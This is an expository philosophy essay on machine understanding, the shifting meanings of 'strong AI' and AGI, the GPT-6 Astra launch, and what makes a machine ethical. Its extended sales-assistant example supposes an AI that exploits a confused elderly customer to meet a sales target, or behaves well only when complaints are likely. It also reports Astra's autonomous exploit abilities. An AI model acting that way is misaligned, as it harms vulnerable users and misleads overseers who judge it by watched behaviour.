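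The researchers took the workspace idea from a neuroscience theory, according to which we are conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning, speech and action. Anthropic has an interest in how people see Claude, but it invited outside scientists to comment. They included Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory and so were hardly neutral about its success. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey.

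If these results hold up, they count against the idea that a language model just retrieves stored replies, but they don't show that it understands in Searle's sense. The Jacobian lens picks out patterns by their connection to words the model might produce, so Searle could say that the researchers have found a pattern for the word "France", which is more syntax, and that the link to the country exists only in their minds. A functionalist would reply that a pattern which leads to the right capital, currency and continent does much of what the concept of France does in a person. More experiments of this kind could show how much of that role the pattern fills, but not whether filling all of it would be enough for understanding.

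The same problem arises with consciousness. Even if Claude had the workspace the theory describes, that would make it conscious only if functionalism is true, which Searle denied. Hugging Face's *J-Space* similarly concludes that the results don't demonstrate whether Claude has subjective experience.

We can't find out whether a model understands language by asking it. In 2024, ChatGPT answered that it understood English, and then, when asked about Searle, that it didn't truly understand meaning. Its training text presumably included plenty of writing about the Chinese Room, so neither answer is much use as evidence. Lindsey tried a better test, inserting the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal activity and measuring the effect on what it reported about its own state. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, summarises the result as a limited and highly unreliable form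 of introspective awareness.

Fenoglio thinks such experiments couldn't show that a model means what it says, however well they went. He argues that making a claim means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge and hold you responsible for. People do all of this for a language model, by deciding whether its output is correct and bearing the consequences of relying on it. He believes this would remain true of much more capable models. Unlike Searle's argument, his depends on a system's place among people, not on what a program is. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a place. He treats whether a model understands as a secondary question, and doesn't answer whether anything inside it grasps what it is told.

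Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more concerned with how readily people see minds in machines. They compare reading a mind into fluent text with seeing a face in the clouds. They point out that a chatbot which converses better than ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist, might only make the illusion stronger. This is a reason to distrust our impressions of a chatbot, and it also applies to people who find it obvious that the Chinese Room understands nothing. Freire and colleagues don't claim that every attribution of a mind to a machine is mistaken, and they think the evidence should include how a system works inside.

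### What philosophers believe

For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 people, of whom 1,785 completed the survey and about 1,030 answered the question on the Chinese Room. Of those who answered it, 67.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, 17.8 per cent thought it does, and 14.9 per cent gave some other answer.

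Searle's conclusion may have less support than the first figure suggests, because Bourget and Chalmers asked about the room and not about programs in general. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand, and anyone who accepts the robot reply can agree too. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, with 33.0 per cent. The survey also found that 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 26.8 per cent rejected it. That view is compatible with Searle's, though, because he allowed that people might one day build a conscious machine.

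Only 3.4 per cent of respondents thought that any AI systems of the time were conscious. They answered two years before ChatGPT appeared, so some may have changed their minds since. They have less reason to change their minds about the Chinese Room, because Searle assumed from the start that its answers were perfect.

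## "Strong AI" as human-level AI, and "narrow AI" as its opposite

While philosophers argued about the Chinese Room, people who build or write about AI systems began to use "strong AI" to describe a machine's level of ability, a question Searle had set aside.

### How the meaning changed

Searle's weak AI was the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig altered this slightly in their standard AI textbook. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, defines the "weak AI hypothesis" as the claim that machines could act intelligently, or at least as if they were intelligent, and the "strong AI hypothesis" as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same distinction.

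Russell and Norvig's strong AI is still a thesis about minds, but their weak AI, unlike Searle's, is a claim about what machines can do. A psychologist who finds a crude program useful for testing a theory of memory can accept weak AI in Searle's sense while doubting that any machine will ever act intelligently. Because Russell and Norvig's weak AI is about machines that act intelligently and their strong AI is about machines that also think, strong AI sounds like a more advanced kind of machine.

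Russell and Norvig wrote that most AI researchers took the weak hypothesis for granted and didn't care about the strong one, as long as their programs worked. They compared asking whether machines can think with asking whether machines can fly or swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this makes no difference to the engineers. These researchers had little reason to reserve "strong AI" for Searle's question, which probably made it easier for others to use the phrase for how much a machine can do.

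The inventor Ray Kurzweil knew the original meaning of "strong AI", having debated machine consciousness with Searle at a conference in 1998. But in his 2005 book he used the term for machine intelligence that equals or exceeds ours. He contrasted it with "narrow AI", meaning AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence to perform" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed infections and recommended treatments, was narrow in this sense. When experts evaluated it in 1979, it did at least as well as any of the doctors it was compared with, but it had no abilities outside its speciality.

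Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become less narrow as researchers combined methods and widened the range of their programs, until machines were as flexible as people. In this view, narrow AI and strong AI lie on a single scale, and engineers can move a system along it.

Other researchers gave the same ambition a new name. Herbert Simon had already expressed it in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. After several such predictions failed, most researchers in the 1990s worked on specific problems such as speech recognition, and some avoided the phrase "human-level AI" for fear of looking like dreamers. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in 1997 in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced and popularized the term around 2002, and researchers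 have held a yearly AGI conference since 2008. AGI was close enough to what Kurzweil called strong AI that people treated the two as synonyms.

Lecture notes from 2019 at Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that can do at least one thing as well as a human or better. This definition makes a pocket calculator weak AI and leaves out Searle's question. Russell and Norvig noted in the fourth edition of their textbook that the meaning of "strong AI" had shifted over time to human-level or general AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a course text from Aalto University, says that people sometimes use "weak" and "strong" loosely for "narrow" and "general", but that Searle's terms address a different question.

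Philosophers have mostly kept Searle's sense, as in the Cambridge chapter *philosophy of ai*, which quotes his definition. Other writers use "strong AI" for superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human. "Weak" has other meanings too. The forecasting site Metaculus asks people to predict when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, where "weakly" means only that the system has to pass easier tests than those in the site's question about general AI. A weakly general system is neither narrow AI nor weak AI in Searle's sense.

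### Why the two pairs of terms don't match

Searle's terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" name views, while "narrow" and "general" describe systems. If "weak AI" means narrow AI, "Siri is weak AI" is true, or at least it was when Siri could do only a few things. In Searle's sense, the sentence is confused because Siri is a system, not a view.

We can compare the two pairs only if we replace Searle's thesis with the question of whether a given system has a mind. We can then sort systems by the answer and by the range of tasks they can do.

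| | Narrow range | General range |
|---|---|---|
| Has a mind | A bat | A human being; a present-day frontier language model (disputed); Searle's room (disputed) |
| Has no mind | A chess program | A present-day frontier language model (disputed); Searle's room (disputed) |

The chess program is the least controversial machine in the table. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it couldn't recognise a face. *Searle*, a set of course notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the usual reason for denying that such a computer has a mind, which is that it is too simple to have intentionality of its own and has at most what its programmers lend it. McCarthy, who was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs, would presumably have said the same of a chess program, so even this placement isn't unanimous.

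Bats interpret sonar signals better than we do but are poor at most of what we value. Most people still believe a bat has experiences, so something can have a mind without a wide range of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to calling the bat narrow without qualification. They think animals such as apes presumably have general intelligence, despite being bad at spelling, and that we call other creatures narrow because we measure them by the tasks we are good at.

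Searle's room belongs in the general column only if its rulebook can handle any conversation. If the rulebook covered only the restaurant stories, the room would be as narrow as the chess program. Searle and his critics disagreed about which row it belongs in. A frontier model, one of the most capable language models available, is easier to place in a column because it can translate, summarise and write software, which is far more than a chess program can do. Whether it has a mind is disputed for the same reasons as with the room.

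People who use "strong AI" to mean both human-level ability and having a mind tend to notice only two of the four combinations of ability and mind, the narrow machine without a mind and the general machine with one. Science fiction may encourage this. Aalto University points out that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, combine broad abilities with apparent feelings, but these examples don't show that one leads to the other.

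### "AI is now general, so it is strong, so it understands"

This argument uses "strong" twice, and it works only if the word means the same thing both times. If "strong" means human-level, the step from "general" to "strong" is trivial because it only replaces one word with another. But the step from "strong" to "understands" then means that any machine with human-level ability understands, which Searle denied and the speaker has given no reason to believe. If "strong" instead means having a mind, the last step is easy to accept, but the speaker has given no reason to think that a general system has a mind.

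The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone persuaded by the Chinese Room may conclude that strong AI is impossible, and then that no machine will ever match people at most tasks. Searle's argument does not support that prediction, because he set no limit on how well computers could perform. The mistake could also be harmful if it led people to ignore what machines can do.

Arguments about ethics can go wrong in the same way. Someone who thinks a machine can't be ethical without strong AI, because ethics requires a mind, might read that general AI has arrived and conclude that machines now have minds, although the news was only about what they can do.

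A more careful speaker could treat general ability as evidence of a mind without equating the two. In people, flexible intelligence goes together with understanding and feeling, so we might expect the same in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason for caution. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which works so differently from a human brain that it combines superhuman skill at some tasks with errors few humans would make. If intelligence matters morally only because it usually accompanies something else, such as sentience, they think we can't assume that it accompanies the same thing in a machine. They don't claim that the connection fails in AI, so general ability might still be some evidence of a mind, though weaker evidence than it is in a person.

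### Definitions of AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that AGI is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

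OpenAI's definition is more demanding in some ways. It requires a system to outperform people without a person directing every action, whereas DeepMind's requires a system only to match people. OpenAI's also covers paid work, much of which is physical, while DeepMind's covers cognitive tasks whether or not anybody pays for them. A system that did accounts, wrote software and drafted contracts better than anyone might meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's, if enough of the economy consists of physical work such as nursing, building and cooking.

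In 2023, DeepMind researchers proposed rating the range of tasks a system can do separately from how well it does them. They defined five levels of AGI: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they placed the ChatGPT of that time at the emerging level. A system can therefore perform weakly and still count as a kind of AGI, so "general" and "strong" are not synonyms in this scheme.

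The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter standard, "strict AGI", which a system meets if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that Schneider thinks developers would have to make today's chatbots worse in some respects and better in others to meet it. She also points out that "general intelligence" can mean the opposite of narrow intelligence, in which case many animals have it.

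Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to rank all systems on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But we have no natural way of deciding how much each goal should count. Suppose a system scores 95 on mathematics and 30 on making sense of everyday scenes, while a typical person scores 60 on both. The system is above the human level if the two tests count equally, with an average of 62.5, but below it if scenes count for 60 per cent of the total, with an average of 56.

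This is a good objection to precise scores, but not to many rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. If a machine were better than people at nearly everything, every sensible weighting would put it ahead. The problem is most serious for systems with very uneven abilities, such as today's language models.

People also change the standard as machines improve. Calculators, programs that read printed text and chess programs all once counted as impressive AI, but people now regard them as ordinary software. McCarthy complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Changing the standard can be unfair, but sometimes it is reasonable. For example, many people thought that playing chess well required broad intelligence until Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

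None of these definitions requires a system to have a mind or guarantees that it would be good at moral judgement. OpenAI and DeepMind both say "most", so a system could meet either definition and still be bad at this. McDermid's explanation of general AI, by contrast, included moral judgement.

Whether moral judgement requires general AI is harder to settle. When Alan Turing listed things that people said a machine could never do, he included telling right from wrong. Russell and Norvig responded that algorithms already performed at human level on tasks that seemed to involve judgement. They cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared simple statistical methods with trained experts at tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The statistical methods did better in 19 of the 20 studies he examined. They also mentioned a program that had graded millions of essays for a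 business school admissions test and agreed with human graders 97 per cent of the time, about as often as two human graders agreed with each other.

These are all narrow systems, so their success counts against the idea that anything involving judgement needs general intelligence. But Meehl's methods predicted facts. A parole board that knows a prisoner has a 20 per cent chance of reoffending still has to decide whether that justifies keeping him in prison. Russell and Norvig concluded only that our first guess about the mental processes behind some behaviour is often wrong. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who is sure, without testing it, that a moral task requires general AI.

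### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people looking back in a few years might decide AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model. He also welcomed his audience to "the AGI era". OpenAI made no formal claim of this kind in its launch materials, and according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

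Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats Brockman's remark as a claim about history rather than a report that anyone had measured AGI. The first smartphone began the smartphone era, though it lacked many features of later phones, and Astra might turn out to be similar. Such a claim is hard to test now because most of the evidence will come later. Bauschard's own verdict is "proto-AGI".

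Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, announcing on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he offered no specific definition or further evidence. Huang also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's units, so he had a commercial reason to make the claim.

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 per cent with a harness adapted to it.

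According to Business Standard, the standard harness removes the model's internal reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies are tested under the same conditions. The adapted harness lets Astra keep its reasoning, much as a person remembers what they have just tried. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

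The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness, the software around Astra. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The headline goes too far, because the same model produced both scores and the harness couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. The lower score is more useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do, since nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by wiping their memory after each move.

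Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize, whose test has "AGI" in its name, said Astra's result was not proof of AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, while the real world is open-ended.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, took a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He expected it to do best where people can check the answers, and to have plenty of problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. If he is right, this matters for ethics, where there is usually no agreed way to check an answer. Marcus was not a neutral judge either. He had argued for years that AI needs to build symbolic models of its surroundings, and felt vindicated when ARC Prize reported that Astra did so.

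After Huang's announcement, Marcus objected that declaring AGI without defining it confuses the debate. He and Miles Brundage had drawn up a list of ten criteria, and he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of them. Diario TI notes that their list is a proposal and not a shared standard, so Astra could score low on it and still be AGI under another definition.

Business Standard compared Astra with OpenAI's definition. On a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while the previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating work that takes several steps. These results suggest progress towards autonomy. But to meet OpenAI's definition, a system must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and we can't tell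 from Astra's scores whether it does without knowing how well people do the same tasks.

Astra is not narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. The public evidence doesn't show that it is AGI by OpenAI's definition, and by DeepMind's the answer depends on which cognitive tasks we include and how we count them. Brockman, Huang and their critics were not arguing about whether Astra understands anything. Marcus did complain that outsiders knew little about how the system works, which made it harder to judge its abilities and risks. This lack of information matters even more for judging whether Astra understands, since Block's lookup table showed that good answers can come from a process without understanding.

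The definitions also leave out how a system behaves. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend. The company also said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, because it could find unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems and exploit them largely by itself. OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted users access to those abilities. By October, according to Live Science, OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A system could outperform people at most paid work, which would make it AGI by OpenAI's definition, and still behave too badly for anyone to release it.

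## What it could mean for a machine to be ethical

People who call a machine ethical may mean only that it does no harm, or they may mean that it deserves praise for what it does.

Suppose a broadband company runs an AI sales assistant on its website and tells it to sell a premium package that costs an extra £25 a month. Edith, who is 82, uses the internet only to email her daughter. She mistakenly believes her email will stop working unless she buys the package, and she asks the assistant how to pay. Most people would agree that it shouldn't take her money while she believes this. The assistant could avoid doing so in several ways, but only some of them would count as ethical by a demanding standard.

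### Good effects and built-in protections

In the weakest sense, a machine is ethical if its effects are acceptable. The assistant meets this standard if Edith doesn't end up with the package, even if only because the payment page crashed. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), uses the term "ethical impact agent" for any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. One of his examples is the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders in Qatar. The term also covers machines that do harm. Moor imagines a program that stores only the last two digits of each year, so it compares dates correctly until 2000 and then makes mistakes, although nobody has changed it. The assistant's good effect is just as fragile, since it will take Edith's money once someone repairs the page.

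The company could instead design the assistant to avoid harm. For example, its programmers might block every sale to a customer over 75 until a member of staff has phoned the customer. Moor calls a machine designed this way an implicit ethical agent. A cash machine is one, because its designers made it pay out the right amount and limit daily withdrawals. As Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), a cash machine's behaviour is consistent with honesty but not motivated by it.

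The age rule protects Edith, but it also delays a 78-year-old retired engineer who knows exactly what he is buying, and it does nothing for a confused 60-year-old. The programmers did the moral thinking in advance, and the assistant can't detect when their rule doesn't suit a case.

### Reasoning from moral considerations

A more sophisticated assistant would work out from Edith's messages that she is mistaken about her email, that she would gain almost nothing from the package, and that selling it to her now would exploit her mistake. It would weigh this against the company's legitimate interest in making sales and conclude that it should correct her before discussing any upgrade. Moor calls a machine that can do this an explicit ethical agent. Such an agent identifies ethical information in a variety of situations, decides what to do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.

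Moor thought the field should aim for explicit agents, which he considered futuristic but achievable. His examples came from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Moor noted that a robot that followed this law strictly might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk. So a machine can reason from moral principles and still behave badly if the principles are bad.

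It is less clear whether a language model could be an explicit ethical agent, since nobody writes its principles into its code. In an earlier article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor required only that the machine have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and adjust them to fit different situations. By this standard, a model could qualify through its behaviour alone. Moor also thought the difference between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be a matter of degree. A stricter test might require evidence that a state inside the model stands for Edith's confusion and affects its answer, as Anthropic's researchers looked for a state that stood for France.

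An explicit ethical agent doesn't have to be a general AI. Formosa and Ryan distinguish agents that handle moral problems in one domain from agents that can handle almost any moral problem. They imagine a self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, steers towards the lane with fewer because this will maximise total happiness. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version already. If applying one crude principle counts as making an ethical decision, this car is a counterexample to McDermid's claim that a car would need general AI to make one.

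### Acting because of moral considerations

An assistant might reason well about Edith and then sell her the package anyway. It might also refuse to sell it for reasons unrelated to her. Perhaps its developers penalised sales that led to complaints, and confused customers often have relatives who complain. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a similar example of a shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his motive is profit. Moor makes the same distinction when he says that explicit ethical agents act from ethics, not merely according to it.

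One way to investigate is to change one fact at a time. If the assistant sells the package to an equally confused customer who has no relatives, it was probably responding to the risk of a complaint. If it refuses her too, but sells the package to a customer who understands it and still wants it, it seems to be responding to the confusion. This is the difference between moral performance, producing outputs or actions that people judge acceptable, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them because of the considerations that make them right.

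The assistant's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) notes that a language model's explanation often comes after its decision and may not reflect how the decision was made. He proposes judging such systems by whether they reliably approximate a moral person's behaviour and can give justifications that people find acceptable. He also redefines moral competence as this kind of reliability, which makes it much closer to what the previous paragraph called performance.

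Brophy's standard is practical for deciding whether to use a system, but why the assistant behaves well matters even to someone who only cares about results. An assistant that responds to the risk of complaints could pass every test in which confused customers have watchful families, then fail customers who have no one looking out for them.

### Responsibility

In the strongest sense, a machine is ethical only if people can properly hold it responsible for what it does, as Edith's daughter might want to if the assistant sold her mother the package. Moor reserves the term "full ethical agent" for agents that also have features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will, and his main example is a normal adult human. "Ethical" here means being a moral agent, so a human salesman who knowingly cheats Edith is a full ethical agent even though he is behaving unethically, while an assistant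 that protects her may not be one.

Moor thinks we could hold a lesser machine only causally responsible, which means identifying it as the cause of the damage and repairing it. He also doubts that a machine needs free will to behave well. People need to resist temptation, but engineers could build robots that have no temptations and are "more like angels" than we are. *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?* describes a standard account of agency under which a robot that merely executes an algorithm and can't act unethically isn't an agent. These views are compatible, because a machine without temptations could treat Edith better than most salesmen would and deserve no credit for it.

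If the assistant can't be at fault, the company might say that it couldn't have predicted the sale, and then nobody would be fully responsible. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can close this gap, for example by making manufacturers or owners liable. A dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that compensation wouldn't satisfy some people, who would still want to see an individual punished. But Edith's daughter could get a refund without anyone deciding whether the assistant deserved blame.

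### Two classifications of moral machines

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* proposes another classification, which compares machines by how independently they act and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. Wallach said on a Carnegie Council podcast that the book was about artificial agents that are sensitive to such considerations and can factor them into their choices. A machine that is low on both measures has only operational morality, because its designers and users control everything morally significant that it does. A machine that is high on both would have full moral agency. Wallach and Allen call the large area in between functional morality.

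| What "ethical" means | How the assistant would meet the standard | Moor's kind of agent | Wallach and Allen's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its effects are acceptable | The payment page crashes before Edith can buy | Ethical impact agent | None |
| Its designers built it to avoid harm | A rule blocks sales to customers over 75 | Implicit ethical agent | Operational morality |
| It reasons from moral considerations | It works out that the sale would exploit Edith's mistake | Explicit ethical agent | Functional morality |
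| It acts because of them | It holds back because she is mistaken | Explicit ethical agent | Functional morality |
| People can hold it responsible | It would deserve blame for cheating her | Full ethical agent | Full moral agency |

The two classifications match only roughly. An aircraft's autopilot has functional morality in Wallach and Allen's scheme because it acts with considerable independence, though it has little sensitivity to moral considerations. Moor would presumably call it an implicit ethical agent, the term he uses for devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground.

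Other philosophers object to how these schemes define agency. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports that Beavers rejected Moor's classification as too human-centred. Beavers counted anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined" as a moral agent, and put responsible moral agents in a separate category. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents aren't agents at all. Beavers and Wandmacher could agree about everything the assistant did for Edith and still disagree about whether it was an agent.

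### Understanding reasons and acting on them

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part of it that concerns moral reasons. He divides normative competence into analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) and practical competence (being disposed to act as those reasons support).

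A system can have analytical competence without practical competence. A language model might give an excellent answer when asked what a sales assistant should do in Edith's case. But if the same model were working as the assistant, with a sales target in its instructions, it might sell her the package. People can be like this too. Lazar observes that those who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route.

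Conversely, some people reliably do the right thing but are bad at explaining moral reasons. An assistant might likewise never pressure anyone, yet give a poor explanation when asked why not. Deliberating sometimes even seems to be a fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man stops to check that morality permits him to save her, he has "one thought too many".

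A system can have analytical competence in ethics without practical competence, so its good answers about ethics are limited evidence of how it will behave. Lazar says his own research has mostly studied analytical competence, and he calls it a bet that this will help with the practical kind. He thinks the connection depends on coherence between what a system represents as right and what it is disposed to do.

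### The objection that this is only safety

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object to the whole project. They argue that researchers who want to build moral machines to prevent harm are really after safety. Manufacturers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and nobody thinks this makes a lawnmower moral. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe around the residents, but it doesn't need to reason about ethics. Ethics also involves rights, freedoms and competing ideas of the good life, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins think we shouldn't call a machine ethical just because it avoids harm.

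They also think the word "ethical" can mislead people into believing that a machine cares about them. Edith might trust an "ethical assistant" more than she would trust sales software. They recommend the name "safe robots" and a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

This is a good objection to calling the assistant ethical because of its age rule. Formosa and Ryan partly agree, since they reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for Moor's explicit and full agents. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that we need explicit agents. They point out that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without making moral decisions. The AI system Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. People can also restrict where they use an unpredictable machine. DeepMind's AlphaGo makes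 moves that its designers can't foresee, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go.

Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster only has to be safe, but they describe three kinds of case in which they think safety isn't enough. First, a machine can allow harm by doing nothing. A robot that would never push you into a river might still leave you to drown in it. Second, a machine may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would if there wasn't enough medicine. Third, safety can conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses to take a drug. They think a machine needs moral judgement in such cases if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

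One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples supports this reply. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. The example shows, as they argue, how hard it is to say what a machine should do. But the breathalyser is a safety device that leaves her in danger because it responds to only one consideration.

Edith's case involves a conflict of values too. If she learns that her email is safe but still wants the package for when her grandchildren visit, protecting her money conflicts with respecting her choice. Moor similarly argues that even if a robot were competent to decide what someone should eat next, that person could reasonably prefer to decide for herself.

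Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the assistant should refer Edith to a member of staff, since she would lose nothing by waiting a day. That would be sensible, but an assistant that referred every customer would be of little use, so it has to pick out the ones who need help. Recognising that Edith is confused, and that her confusion matters, is already part of moral judgement.

Lazar makes this argument more generally. As AI agents become more capable and take on more kinds of work, the number of situations they might face grows very quickly. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts could affect what the sales assistant should do, such as whether the customer asked for the package or understands the price. These can combine in 2^20 ways, or more than a million, and an agent that also managed people's money and travel would face far more. Lazar concludes that nobody can write and enforce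 a list of rules for all these situations, any more than they could for human conduct. A broad rule, such as "don't sell to anyone who doesn't understand what they are buying", covers many cases at once, but something still has to judge whether Edith understands. If people reviewed every decision, we would lose most of the benefit of having the agent.

Some developers hope to use outside controls instead, such as a second program that blocks bad outputs. Lazar replies that the second program would need normative judgement, which seems right if the agent is general. He agrees that developers could avoid the problem by limiting what agents can do, but thinks this would sacrifice a lot of value and become harder as systems improve. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins might accept that sacrifice. Lazar's argument is therefore strongest for people who have already decided to use general agents, and it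 doesn't show that such agents must be conscious or deserve blame.

### Which senses presuppose a mind

Having acceptable effects doesn't require a mind, and neither does having built-in protections. A cash machine has both.

Most writers on machine ethics would say the same about reasoning from moral considerations. Moor argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it gets the information it needs and processes it properly, and he thinks the same could be true of ethics. Searle would object that the assistant's symbols are about Edith only because people interpret them that way, so it doesn't literally reason about her. He could still accept that the assistant treats her as well as it would if it did reason about her.

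Whether acting because of moral considerations requires a mind depends on what "because" means. If it means only that Edith's confusion changes what the assistant does, then on most accounts the assistant doesn't need a mind, and experiments that change one fact at a time can test for this effect. If it means that concern for Edith moves the assistant, then the assistant does need a mind, and those experiments can't establish that it has one.

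On most accounts, responsibility requires a mind, because blame seems to presuppose someone who understood what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise. Some philosophers disagree, and Formosa and Ryan describe a proposal to treat certain machines as legal persons, as the law already treats corporations. Corporations aren't conscious, but they act through people who are, whereas the sales assistant might have no conscious mind inside it.

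## What it could mean to teach a machine: rules, examples and written principles

A company that wants its sales assistant to treat Edith well could write rules into it, train it on examples of good conduct, or train it on written principles and the reasons for them. People call all three methods teaching, though whether the word fits depends on what teaching is. Philosophers have asked that question about human virtue since ancient Greece.

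### Whether people can teach virtue

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, a young aristocrat asks Socrates whether people acquire virtue by teaching, by practice or by nature. Socrates reasons that if virtue were knowledge, there would be teachers of it, as there are of medicine, but he can't find any. Leading Athenians paid for their sons to learn riding and wrestling, yet couldn't pass on their own good character. He suggests that good people may have only correct opinions rather than knowledge. A guide with a correct opinion about the road to the town of Larissa will get you there as well as one who knows the way. But Socrates thinks such opinions don't last until a person works out why they are true.

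Aristotle, Plato's pupil, thought that instruction matters less for learning good character than for learning geometry. In his view, people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building, so children need good habits before they can follow arguments about justice. But a just person must also know what they are doing, choose just acts for their own sake and act from a settled character. A girl who shares her sweets because her father is watching has made a start, but she is not yet a just person.

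The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle returned to Plato's question in the twentieth century. Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, argues that the question was one source of Ryle's interest in knowing how to do things, as opposed to knowing facts. A child can learn that Lima is the capital of Peru just by being told. Skills require training, which Ryle distinguished from drill. Army recruits learn to slope arms by repeating the same movements until they can do them without thinking, but they learn to read a map from an instructor who criticises their attempts and so develops their own judgement.

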